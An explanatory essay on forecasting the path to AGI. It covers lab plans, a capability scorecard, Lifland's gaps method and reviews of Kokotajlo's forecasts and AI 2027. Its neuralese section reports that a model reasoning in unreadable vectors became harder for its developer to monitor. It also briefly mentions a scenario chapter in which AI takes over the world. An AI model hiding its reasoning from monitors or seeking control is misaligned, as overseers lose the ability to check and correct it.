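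In March 2026 the laboratory published a broader list. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) said that the field had no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI and proposed one based on human cognition. In a blog post with the same title, Burnell and Kelly (2026) named ten abilities they hypothesised would be important, including attention, learning, memory, reasoning and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). They also launched a competition to build tests for these abilities. The laboratory was still collecting the tests it would need to see which gaps remained, and the framework gives no method for producing the abilities it names.

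### Anthropic's direction

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) recalls Dario Amodei's 2024 prediction of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026. It also quotes an August 2025 interview in which Amodei mentioned two possible methods for continual learning. Developers could train a model to be especially good at learning from its context window, or let it change its weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) while it is in use. He thought many ideas "very close to the ideas we have now" might work.

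Amodei's first suggestion would leave the model unchanged after each conversation, so its new knowledge would last only as long as someone kept the text. His second could make the knowledge permanent, but a model that keeps changing might also lose old skills or pick up errors. That he named both is useful evidence that researchers have approaches to start with. He did not say which one Anthropic would choose, and an interview answer commits the company to much less than a dated target does.

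### The rival plans

Two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, published plans in 2022 that do not rely on making language models larger. Both plans include a method as well as a goal.

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a system built around a world model, a component that predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. Other components perceive the surroundings, score possible outcomes and choose actions. The world model would learn mostly by watching, and would predict the important features of a scene instead of every pixel. In 2024 LeCun said that reaching human-level AI this way would take "at least a decade and probably much more".

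*The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, by Richard Sutton and two colleagues, sets out twelve steps towards an agent that learns from its own experience. The first step is to build simple algorithms that never stop learning, and later steps add prediction, control and planning. In 2024 Sutton gave a 25% chance that people would understand intelligence by 2030, though he may not have meant that anyone would have built AGI by then. He also said that researchers should aim for 2030 knowing they would probably miss it, so the year is more a target than a forecast.

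| Plan | What it names | Date or duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A goal, with a method in outline | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Google DeepMind, in Hassabis's account | Missing abilities, with some candidate methods | AGI around 2030, as he said in April 2026 |
| Anthropic, in Amodei's account | A goal, with two candidate methods for one missing ability | As early as 2026, as he said in 2024 |
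| LeCun | A goal and a method | At least ten years from 2024 |
| Sutton | A goal and a method | 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030 |

The plans that describe a method in most detail come with the more cautious dates. Researchers who have to name every step see more places where the work could stall, which may explain their caution. But five plans are too few to establish a pattern, and LeCun and Sutton also had further to go, since their designs had produced nothing as capable as the best language models.

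The plans also differ in the order of work. Sutton puts continual learning first and builds everything else on it. The large laboratories have trained very capable models that stop learning when training ends, and they hope to add continual learning later. If Sutton is right, they may have to rebuild much of what they have. Together, the five plans indicate that continual learning matters, but not whether it has to come first.

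### Scoring the distance to AGI

Adam Khoja, a researcher at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott, of the magazine AI Frontiers, listed the gaps and also judged how hard each one would be to close. They started from a definition that Khoja had helped to write, in *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities divide up, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people.

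The list has ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each counts for a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%.

Khoja and Hiscott then sorted only the abilities where the models had lost points into three grades, by the size of the advance each would need. The smallest is ordinary research and engineering, which improves systems a little at a time. The next is a standard breakthrough, about as large as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. The largest is a paradigm shift, which reshapes the field, as the Transformer network design did when developers began to train it on huge amounts of text. Their evidence dates from October 2025.

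| Ability | Evidence | Advance they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial test called SPACE, up from GPT-4o's 43.8%; people average 88.9% | Ordinary engineering |
| World modelling (part of visual processing) | The best models barely beat chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible | Ordinary engineering |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when a visual puzzle came as text | Ordinary engineering |
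| Auditory processing | A start-up's voice models beat those of the largest laboratories | Ordinary engineering |
| Speed | GPT-5 was slower than people at some visual, audio and computer tasks | Ordinary engineering |
| Working memory | GPT-5 scored 59.7% on a test of spatial memory, up from GPT-4o's 38.8% but still below the human average | Ordinary engineering |
| Long-term memory retrieval | GPT-5 gave invented answers to over 30% of the questions on one test; Anthropic's models did so far less often | Ordinary engineering |
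| Long-term memory storage (continual learning) | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | A standard breakthrough |

They concluded that reaching AGI would take one standard breakthrough and a lot of ordinary work. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

Because of how the score is weighted, that forecast cannot come true without continual learning. A model with perfect marks in the other nine abilities and zero in long-term storage would score 90%, so it would need at least half marks in storage to reach Khoja's threshold. But storage accounted for only ten of the 43 points that GPT-5 fell short of a perfect score. About three-quarters of the missing points required work that Khoja and Hiscott considered ordinary. They also warn that a system may be only as strong as its weakest ability, in which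 case an average score would not show how far it still has to go.

Any extrapolation of the scores has the same problem. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, would reach 95% in the second half of 2028, close to Khoja's median. But both models scored zero for storage, so the line's slope comes entirely from other abilities.

Some of the grades have better support than others. One laboratory had already done much better than another on hallucination, the tendency to state false things confidently, which is good evidence that known methods work on it. The rapid gains in visual reasoning are also decent evidence for that grade. The support for the world modelling grade is much weaker, because the best models were near chance and LeCun argues that they may need a more fundamental advance. Khoja and Hiscott replied only that general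 progress tends to improve many abilities at once, and that large gains from ordinary engineering would not surprise them.

The grade for continual learning depends on a comparison with reasoning models, a breakthrough whose size people could judge only after OpenAI had made it. Khoja and Hiscott could cite laboratories' attention to continual learning and Amodei's candidate ideas, but no system that had partly solved the problem. They called it the most uncertain gap in both timing and solution.

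Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the evidence about newer models is indirect. In April 2026 the Y Combinator interviewer described agents that process their memories in nightly "dream cycles", but he called these arrangements duct tape, and Hassabis agreed. In October Tom's Guide still described models that do not automatically update their underlying knowledge when they meet something new. OpenAI's November findings suggest that consistency was also unsolved, since agents there sometimes handed in apparently finished work that people had to correct substantially. The models had clearly improved at many tasks in the year since Khoja and Hiscott wrote, but the gap they graded hardest was still on the list.

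The definition itself provides some of the best evidence for the view, because Khoja and Gary Marcus, two of its 33 authors, disagree sharply about the date but put their names to the same list of abilities. Marcus expects no AGI this decade, though he may have had a stricter standard in mind when he said so. Agreement on the list is also limited. Google DeepMind chose ten abilities from research on human cognition too, but its ten are different and include separate entries for metacognition and attention, which the definition doesn't list separately.

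### Putting a time on each gap

In early 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, developed a method he calls "benchmarks plus gaps" for forecasting a date from a list of gaps. He starts with a test that AI systems will soon pass and identifies what would still separate them from a useful worker.

Lifland first chose an endpoint, the moment when AI makes algorithmic progress about five times as fast as it would be without any AI built after 2024. He argued that AI would reach this point if it could do almost all research engineering (setting up and monitoring experiments) and had at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading laboratory. He then picked the most relevant benchmark, a set of research-engineering tasks called RE-Bench. Based on past trends, he gave about even odds that by the end of 2025 AI would saturate it, meaning that scores would be too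 high to be informative.

Next he listed what a system could lack even after it had saturated the benchmark:

- the ability to work on tasks that take people much longer
- the ability to make progress when feedback is slow or unclear
- the ability to work in very large bodies of code
- low enough cost and high enough speed to be worth using instead of people

He also allowed for gaps he had not thought of. For each gap, he estimated how long it would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress, then adjusted the total for growth in computing power and the help AI would give its developers. He thought the endpoint plausible by the end of 2028, and AGI plausible within a year or so after that.

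As an invented example, suppose the four gaps would take 12, 9, 6 and 9 months to close at the old pace, one after another, for a total of 36 months. If AI assistance doubles the pace, the total falls to 18 months. A fifth gap that nobody listed, which would take 24 months at the old pace, adds 12 months at the doubled pace and brings the total to 30. If developers can work on all the gaps at once, the slowest gap matters more than the total.

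Lifland's method is more informative than a bare list because the forecaster has to give a time for each item, so readers can later find out which estimate was wrong. Its main weakness is that those times draw on how fast AI has improved on benchmarks. When developers can score an ability, they can train systems to improve at it and quickly find out whether a change has worked. They can't do either with an ability that nobody can score. Progress on the gaps should therefore be slower than progress on the benchmarks, but it is impossible to tell from the past record how much slower.

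Research taste is a clear example. It is hard to define and harder to write a test for. Lifland included it in his endpoint in early 2025, and OpenAI's researchers were still complaining about its absence in November 2026. In the same period, OpenAI's agents succeeded alone on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models, which suggests that large, complicated software also remained difficult. Lifland had named real obstacles, but the harder part of the method was estimating how many months each would take to overcome.

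### How far to trust a plan

A laboratory's plan is partly a prediction, but it also affects the outcome. When OpenAI makes an automated researcher its main goal, it assigns people and computing power to the problem, which makes success more likely. A plan is therefore good evidence of what a laboratory will try, but much weaker evidence of whether the attempt will work.

OpenAI's first target has come due. Pachocki announced it eleven months ahead, and the company declared it met on time. This is a modest success for planning, because "the level of a research intern" left OpenAI plenty of room to decide what would qualify, and the company both ran the measurements and judged the result. The success rates it highlighted in November are also for tasks of up to eight hours, so they do not directly test its claim about tasks that take a few days.

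Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from these plans. OpenAI says it weighs openness about its research against the need to protect security and proprietary information. A laboratory may already have solved something that outsiders still count as missing, which would leave less work than the public list suggests. It may also have found an obstacle that it hasn't disclosed.

Money affects the dates that laboratories give for AGI more than their lists of what they still have to build. A company benefits if the investors it needs for its next training run, or the researchers it is trying to hire, think AGI is close. The motive need not be financial. Hassabis has admitted that he meant some of his urgent language to get the attention of governments and the public. Academics also have reasons to be optimistic, since few people spend years on a programme that they expect to fail. LeCun has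 warned people to distrust anyone, including himself, who claims to have the secret of AGI and promises it within ten years.

The most credible parts of a plan are those that don't help its author's case. OpenAI had an incentive to present its agents as independent researchers, yet it reported that they needed close supervision and that most of the core ideas still came from people. Agreement between rivals also adds some credibility. Hassabis, Amodei and Sutton promote different designs, but all three treat continual learning as necessary or worth solving. They have at least three approaches: replaying past experience, changing a finished model's weights while people use it, and designing algorithms that never stop learning. Researchers have published work on each approach, but none of the plans explains how to make continual learning work at the scale of a leading language model.

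## Did earlier research and plans foretell what came next?

Most of the laboratories' plans have target dates that haven't arrived, so this section uses older forecasts to test whether announced research predicts later advances. A forecast may be right about what people will build but wrong about when, so each one below gets separate scores for content (whether the advances it named happened), order (whether they came in the sequence it gave) and timing (how early or late they were). If the path is more predictable than the date, forecasts should do well on content and badly on timing.

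### A 2021 history of the years to 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo (2021) published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of the future. He made his best guess about 2022, assumed it had come true to predict 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly.

The essay diverged from events less than Kokotajlo expected. Two reviews have gone through it claim by claim. An outside reader wrote *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), and Collier interviewed Kokotajlo about what he got right and wrong for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). The table gives a selection of the claims.

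| Entry | Hits | Misses | Too vague to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots that people enjoy | Leaves out the US chip export controls that came that year | "The hype is building" |
| 2023 | Training a top model costs over $100 million, and revenue covers it within about a year | None that the reviews single out | Whether chatbots have "common sense understanding" |
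| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Hype fades; the chip shortage eases; AI propaganda spreads widely | AI's effect on chip design is "small but growing" |
| 2025 | Developers make models run longer before they answer; safety researchers tempt models to misbehave | AI first matches experts at the board game Diplomacy; developers train agents on games | Tests of models' honesty give "confusing" answers |
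| 2026 | AI assistants do useful paid work | Political camps build separate internets; assistants play video games with their users | How far market forces shape what chatbots say about their feelings |

The outside reader found 35 claims in the entries for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong. The share judged fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. These figures are rough, because the reader spent about an hour on the verdicts and relied mostly on intuition. The reader ranked the claim that nobody would train anything "substantially bigger" in 2024 among the most impressive hits, but Collier pointed out that some bigger models did appear.

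The essay did well at predicting what would be developed and in what order. Kokotajlo summarizes it as a move from models that predict text to chatbots that generate it, then to models that write notes to themselves before they answer, and finally to agents. All of these arrived, in that order. He told Collier that he had looked at the technology of 2021, asked what "the obvious next step" would be, and taken some of his numbers from trends in Cotra's work. This is close to the kind of reasoning that should be possible if the view is right.

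Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was right that developers would try to build agents, but it was less accurate about the method. He expected them to train language models on games, especially Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another. Developers instead trained the models on coding, mathematics and web research, so a company that had followed the essay would have spent its money on the wrong training tasks.

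Timing was uneven too. Kokotajlo's essay put the struggle over chips in 2024 and human-level play at Diplomacy in 2025, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that both came in late 2022. Useful agents came roughly when he said they would. Kokotajlo thinks he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. His boldest date has not yet arrived. He later wrote that in 2021 his median forecast for AGI had been about 2029, and that in his unfinished chapter for 2027, AI took over the world. Because he never published that chapter, reviewers have scored only his predictions for the years before it.

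### Where reasoning models came from

OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in 2024, write out a long series of steps before they answer. The main ideas behind them had been in print for years. *Show Your Work* (Nye et al., 2021) trained language models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad". *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) found that large models solved many more word problems when the prompt contained worked examples. *STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2022) had a model write out its reasoning, then trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), from OpenAI, trained a second model to judge each step of a solution.

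OpenAI did not publish its full method, so outsiders can't say how much each paper contributed to it. But the weak form of the view easily passes this test, because the earlier papers are specific and anyone could have read them before the release.

It is harder to find people who predicted that this line of work would win. Kokotajlo came close in his entry for 2025, where making models bigger is "not what's cool anymore" and developers make them run longer instead. He also expected developers to train these systems by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. He wrote this before any of the four papers appeared.

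Kokotajlo's forecast did not match events exactly. He imagined "bureaucracies" of many models that pass work to one another, whereas the first reasoning models each wrote at length on their own. In his entry for 2024, written reasoning works much worse than people had hoped, because the models get distracted and end up producing gibberish. OpenAI's o1 came out in September 2024, so he had the broad idea right but his date was slightly late.

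Leopold Aschenbrenner also argued in his essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, three months before the release, that letting models think for much longer would bring large gains. He had worked at OpenAI until that spring, so he may have drawn on more than published papers. Two forecasts, one of them from a recent insider, are weak evidence that ordinary readers of the literature could have predicted which approach would succeed.

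### AI 2027 against the record

*AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with Lifland and others, contains more numerical claims than his earlier essay. Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

The team graded its own numerical predictions by pace, where 100% means that a quantity is changing as fast as it does in the scenario. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported an overall pace of about 65%, which means that a change that takes a year in the scenario takes about eighteen months in reality. Individual results varied widely.

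| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, which gave 58–66%. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Even for a measured quantity like the time horizon, the result depends on which graph is used, because the one the team published with the scenario contained an error. Actual progress has been at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a corrected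 version.

AI's effect on the speed of AI research looks far behind the scenario's schedule, partly because the AI Futures Project's original estimate for early 2025 was too high. The project has since explained that it made that estimate before METR reported an experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

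In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues repeated the exercise and estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as a working figure. By then they had removed some predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had risen much more slowly than the scenario predicted. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that progress was catching up with the scenario.

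Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. As predicted, companies advertised agents as personal assistants, few people used them, and coding agents spread quickly even though they made mistakes. Lifland and colleagues thought their account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was especially accurate. They had also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but they saw no sign of that. Their largest numerical error was to expect far more public concern about AI than a survey found.

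Many of the correct predictions in *AI 2027* were easier to make than those in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that one passage, about companies writing down rules for their models' behaviour, was already true when they published it. OpenAI was also selling an early computer-using agent by then. Comparing the pace of real progress with the scenario's also assumes that events are following the path the scenario describes. If that path led to a dead end in 2027, the pace figures for 2025 and 2026 could look much the same. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* covers more technological transitions than his earlier essay, including a move to continual learning and an explosive acceleration of AI research, and should be harder to get right.

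### Reasoning without words

*AI 2027* also named a research idea and predicted when a laboratory would adopt it. A large language model processes its input through a stack of perhaps a hundred layers, one after another, and a hard problem may need more steps than that. Reasoning models get around this limit by writing an intermediate result as text and passing that text through the layers again. But inside the model the result is a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and much of its detail is lost when the model turns it into words.

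In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta published a way round this, in which the model feeds the vector directly back into its early layers. *AI 2027* cites their paper in a passage reproduced in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, and estimates that such a model could pass on over 1,000 times more information than it can in text. It calls these vectors "neuralese" because people can't read them. In the scenario, the leading company adopts the method in March 2027.

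In 2025 there was a good reason to doubt that developers would adopt language models with loops. An ordinary language model can learn from every word of a passage at once, but one with a loop must finish each step before starting the next, so it trains slowly. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* counted at least ten papers in a year that tried to add loops to language models. It also argued that slow training matters less in the late stages, when developers reward whole answers instead of single words. In April 2026, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu of Google DeepMind added that models without loops are limited in how long they can follow a changing situation. Each update pushes the model's record of the situation into a deeper layer, until it runs out of layers. The model can get around this by writing out its reasoning, but they consider that wasteful.

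That September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). The report described a new architecture that could make Astra's reasoning harder to monitor, Hashim writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it* (2026). OpenAI said its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" compared with the previous model, according to Mint's *Caution*. A later OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to Astra listed architecture among the reasons the models write out less of their reasoning, Inc. Russia reports.

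Whether this fulfils the prediction depends on how closely the two designs must match. In published designs with recurrent depth, a model runs some of its layers several times before it produces each word. The scenario's model carries its vectors from one step to the next and also keeps a long-term memory in vectors. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, by a co-author of *AI 2027*, says that neuralese recurrence has arrived and then asks whether it is exactly the kind in the scenario. If the reports are accurate, the prediction was right that a leading laboratory would let its model do more of its reasoning in vectors, but its date was about six months too late. The reports concern only one laboratory, and they don't establish that Astra has the long-term memory.

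This supports the view more strongly than the reasoning models do, because the forecasters picked a published paper, predicted in print that laboratories would take up its idea, and gave a month.

### Forecasts of test scores

Timing forecasts are easiest to score when someone else has set the question in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey taken in late 2024 and early 2025. In it, 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025.

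| Question | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
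| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Forecasters had some help on FrontierMath, because OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. Anyone who took this into account had a much smaller increase left to predict.

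The forecasters did worse on events outside the tests. They underestimated the three companies' revenue, only partly because the survey's revenue figure was several months old. Many expected revenue to double or triple within a year. Even tripling from the actual figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 would have brought it to $19.2 billion, far below the outcome.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. One standard measure of such forecasts, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better:

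(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but they provide no evidence that people who can predict test scores can also predict the consequences of those scores.

People who forecast test scores well also did not share any particular view about AGI. Those who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this is because two people can agree on next year's scores but disagree about how much those scores matter. For the view that the path is more predictable than the date, these results are evidence only about timing, because the people who write a benchmark have already chosen what to forecast.

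### Why finding an ancestor proves little

After an idea succeeds, it is easy to find the paper that introduced it. Suppose researchers publish 200 ideas for improving language models, and five become essential. A historian who starts from those five will find a published source for each, but a forecaster who picks five of the 200 at random will find, on average, one essential idea in every eight such attempts.

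A historian can also choose how closely an earlier design must resemble a later one to count as its precursor. Neural networks with loops are decades older than the Transformer, the design without loops that displaced them in language models. If the next important system uses loops, people will say that the idea was there all along, but they could say the same if it used some other old design.

All of this is consistent with the weak form of the view, which requires only that forerunners were published. But to name the remaining work in advance, someone has to pick the five from the 200. The four papers behind reasoning models show that the ideas were available, but not that a reader in 2023 could have ranked them above the many others in print.

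The same problem affects forecasters, because if enough people publish forecasts, a few will look accurate by luck. People still discuss Kokotajlo's essay because it turned out well, while many confident predictions from the same years did not. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of that year his company would have AGI, by which he meant an algorithm that could prove theorems as well as he could.

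Kokotajlo's success was probably not all luck. In 2021 he challenged future critics to produce a history from that year that was as detailed as his and more accurate, and neither review mentions one. *AI 2027* is also less open to this objection, because it was famous before most of its predictions came due. Its record is decent, though progress has clearly been slower than in the scenario, and that record may be a better guide to its authors' skill than the earlier success.

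### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with a fixed list of narrowly described advances, such as "a leading model keeps new skills for a month without retraining". The forecaster would give each advance a probability, a range of dates and a place in the order in which they expect the advances to happen. Years later, judges who had not seen the forecaster's list would list the advances that had mattered most. Without the judges' list, a forecaster could score well by naming many small advances and missing the large one.

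Suppose the first list has 20 entries and the judges later name ten major advances, six of which are on it. The forecaster scores 60% on content. Those six advances form 15 pairs, and if the list has 11 of the pairs in the right order, it scores 73% on order, where guessing would give 50%. Timing could be scored by the typical error in months and by how often the true date fell inside the stated range. All of these scores should be compared with a baseline, such as a list of the 20 most-cited research topics, because a forecaster who can't beat that list has added nothing to a citation count.

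Since 2018, the annual State of AI Report has published roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months and graded them in the following edition. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions up to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Publishing the predictions in advance avoids the worst of the hindsight bias. But they are self-graded, extend only one year ahead, and do not rank the field's research ideas, so the 48% hit rate is weak evidence about whether anyone can foresee the path to AGI.

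Comparing forecasters who make conflicting predictions would also help. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by a critic of *AI 2027*, predicts among other things that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. The two forecasts differ enough that the events of that year will count against at least one of them.

Secrecy would make it harder to score the content of predictions than their dates, because judges would need to know what is inside the leading models. The most interesting claims are also the last that can be checked. For example, "AGI by 2027" was still open in a 2026 scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, two years after the essay came out.

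## Could the remaining work need an idea nobody has had yet?

A laboratory can only plan around ideas that someone has already had. If AGI needs a further idea, every published list of the remaining work is incomplete, and reading more papers won't reveal the gap. This objection to the view has three premises:

- present methods lack some ability that AGI requires
- no method that anyone knows of would supply it
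- nobody can schedule the arrival of a new idea

People who say AI needs "a new paradigm" agree that it lacks some ability, but they disagree about whether anyone already has a method for it. A good method that sits unused in an old paper is compatible with the weak form of the view that AI's path is predictable, which requires only that early versions of the needed methods have been published.

### Four accounts of what is missing

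Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, thinks a great many ideas are missing. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, he starts from the claim that a strong mind needs a large number of algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them by trying a vast range of designs over a very long time, with detailed feedback on how well each one worked. People have found few of them, he argues, and there is only weak evidence that today's systems contain the rest. These systems do poorly on really new tasks and need far more data than a person does. Someone who knew everything a language model knows could also do many things that the model can't.

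His main concern is where a system's ideas come from. A child works out what a chair is largely alone and then learns the word for it, whereas a language model, in his view, mostly copies concepts from people. He therefore doubts that AI's continuing mastery of new tasks shows it will soon be creative. He compares that inference to being amazed that the first search engines could produce an excellent poem in seconds, when somebody else had written it.

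In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, TsviBT (2023) gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within about 10 to 15 years. Readers asked what would change his mind, and he had trouble giving a clean test. He first suggested removing every trace of angular momentum from a model's training data and seeing whether the model could learn to reason about it from examples. He later called this test confused, because a concept like that has a long history and is connected to many others. He also named three things he did not expect AI to do soon: invent many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on its own, and match the language models of the time with 300 times less data, which is the only one of the three that is easy to score.

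Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, thinks one fairly simple idea is missing. In *Foom & Doom 1* he calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and offers the human cortex as proof that it exists. The cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit in a small genome. That one design was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Researchers have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a program that does what the cortex does.

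If such a valuable idea exists, why has nobody found it? Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he gives examples, including wheels on suitcases. Elegant ideas can also be hard to find. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. These examples show that an important idea could still be undiscovered, but not that language models need it. Byrnes believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, but he doesn't argue for this.

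Yann LeCun also thinks language models are the wrong design. Shortly before he left Meta in 2025, he said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026). If he is right, the large laboratories have backed the wrong method. That would count against the strong form of the view but not against the weak form, because he has already published the alternative he favours.

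Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is the mildest of the four critics. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, because models lacked continual learning, could not use computers reliably and had other cognitive weaknesses. He called these problems difficult but tractable. His position is close to the view that the path is more predictable than the date, since he can list the remaining work, expects people to finish it, and estimates the date from how long such work usually takes.

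| Critic | What present methods lack | Has anyone had the idea? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen | The ability to originate concepts | No, and many ideas are missing | 3–10% chance of AGI within 10–15 years of 2023 |
| Byrnes | The brain's general learning algorithm | No, but it may be a single idea | Probably 5–25 years |
| LeCun | A model of how the world responds to actions | Yes, he has published a design | At least ten years from 2024 |
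| Karpathy | Continual learning and several other abilities | In part | About ten years from 2025 |

A survey often cited in support of the objection has the same ambiguity. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported the answers of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about scaling, although some writers repeat the result as a verdict on language models. A respondent who thought AGI needed larger models plus a known method for continual learning could have answered "unlikely". The survey is good evidence that many researchers expect scaling alone to fall short, but it does not measure how many of them think the missing method is unknown.

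### Replies from evolution and from trial and error

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post drew the opposite conclusion from his point about evolution. The commenter argued that evolution solved every problem on the way to human intelligence by blind trial and error, so there can't be many separate problems of extreme difficulty. Language models are evidence that people can solve at least some of them much faster. The argument limits how hard the problems can be, but the limit is very high, because evolution had millions of years and a planet to experiment on.

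Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, offered a better reason to expect new ideas soon. He argued that researchers can often find a simple, revealing experiment by intuition, without understanding why it will work, as long as they have new components to combine. Guesswork is less likely to succeed when no new components have appeared for years and people have already tried the easy combinations. Large language models had recently supplied many new components, and researchers had not had time to try them all. Nesov conceded that this wave of progress might still end before AGI. If he is right, people can judge whether new ideas are likely to come quickly, even though they can't predict when a particular one will arrive.

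Demski replies that the laboratories have already changed their methods twice. A model that only predicts human text can hardly do better than what people commonly write. Training on human ratings, which produced ChatGPT in 2022, raised that limit to answers that people can recognise as better. Reasoning models then learned from tasks that a program could mark, so a person did not have to judge each answer. Demski concludes that laboratories are willing to change methods when progress slows.

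At an earlier debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, an audience member objected that Demski was playing whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness that Benson-Tilsen named, but he should expect more that nobody had named yet. Demski answered that developers can miss a weakness at first and fix it later, so they don't need a general theory of intelligence that covers every obstacle in advance. His answer works well for a long list of small gaps but is less convincing for one deep gap, because repeated attempts help little when developers don't know what to try.

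Demski also answers the point about data. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters. By changing the models' design and training repeatedly on the same text, they have reached about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. That shows that the large amount of data models need isn't fixed, but GPT-2 was a weak model and the method may not work for harder skills. Driving shows how large the gap between human and machine learning can be. A teenager in Florida needs 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence, while Waymo's system had driven more than 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation, when Transformer compared the two.

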